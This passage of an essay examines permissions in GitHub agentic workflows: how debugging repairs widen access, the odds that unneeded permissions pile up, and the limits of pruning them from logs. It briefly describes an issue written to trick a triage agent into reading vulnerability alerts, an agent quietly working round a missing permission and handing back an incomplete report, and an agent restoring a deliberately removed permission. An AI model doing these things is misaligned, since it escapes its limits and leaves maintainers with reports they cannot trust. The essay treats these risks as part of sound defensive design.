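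The documented examples can also allow more network access than a fix requires. GitHub's debugging guide shows a blocked connection to `registry.npmjs.org`, where JavaScript programs download packages. The sample repair allows that domain, the whole `node` bundle, the `python` bundle and the defaults. GitHub probably wanted to show the available options, but an agent that copied the repair would allow access to Python download sites to fix a JavaScript problem.

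Broad toolsets can require broad permissions. The November 2025 security scan reported three workflows that lacked permissions for their chosen toolsets. Two needed read access to issues and pull requests. The third, apparently a deliberate example, needed three write permissions. Somebody replied by telling Q, one of GitHub's agents, to update all three but "only add read permissions". This ruled out the most dangerous change, adding write permissions. Smaller toolsets might have made some of the additions unnecessary.

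A rough calculation shows how small mistakes could add up. If each repair has a probability *q* of leaving an unnecessary permission and nobody ever removes one, the chance of at least one after *r* repairs is

`1 − (1 − q)ʳ`

If *q* is 10%, that is about 65% after ten repairs. The 10% is invented, and real repairs aren't independent, but even a fairly careful debugging agent could leave most long-lived workflows with something they don't need.

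Some things counteract this. Strict mode rejects direct write permissions, and a workflow that starts with `read-all` can't get many more read permissions, so its repairs would widen the tools, domains or tokens instead. Maintainers also remove access on their own initiative. *Harden gardener investigation workflow* describes a project that reduced an issue-investigation agent's token from write to read-only access and removed its tools for editing and committing code, so the agent now only describes a fix. The project made the change to prevent unintended changes, and there is no evidence from logs in the description.

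### Removing permissions that never appear in the logs

An agent could also use logs to narrow a workflow's permissions. It would list the tool calls from many runs, work out which permission each call needed and propose removing any permissions that no call used. If 50 triage runs had only read issues and CODEOWNERS, the agent could suggest replacing `read-all` with `issues: read` and `contents: read`. GitHub's auditing guide doesn't describe a report that does this, and no published test shows how well it works.

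The main difficulty is rare needs. If a workflow uses a permission in a share *p* of its runs and the runs are independent, the probability that it never appears in *n* runs is

`(1 − p)ⁿ`

For a permission used in 2% of runs, the chance of missing it in 50 runs is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

| Share of runs that use the permission | Unseen in 10 runs | Unseen in 50 runs | Runs needed to bring this below 5% |
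|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 149 |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 299 |

`gh aw logs` covers 10 runs by default, which is far too few for this purpose. A project with ten new issues a day would accumulate 149 triage runs in about two weeks, but a weekly report would take nearly three years to reach that number.

The risk grows if several permissions are rarely used. If three permissions are each used in 2% of runs, independently of one another, there is a 74% chance that at least one goes unused in 50 runs. Permission use also tends to cluster. A workflow might read deployment records only around a quarterly release, so 50 daily runs between releases would include no such reads.

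Removing a permission is still a fairly safe experiment when a failed run does little harm, because the log would show the rejected request. But the running agent might work around the problem and produce an incomplete result, like a daily report with no discussions in it. The prompt should therefore tell the agent to report any data it couldn't get.

A permission that appears in the logs isn't necessarily needed either. The triage agent might read pull requests while looking for duplicates and learn nothing from them. A stranger could also write an issue that tricks it into reading vulnerability alerts, and the log would then show that the workflow uses that permission. The agent reviewing the logs should therefore match each permission to a step in the prompt and ask a person about any that don't fit, because keeping every permission in the logs would include the one the attacker used.

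If the next debugging agent finds a 403 error in one rare run, it may restore the permission because there is no record that somebody removed it on purpose. A comment beside the permission list, such as "no access to discussions; a person handles those issues", would give the agent a reason to leave the list alone.
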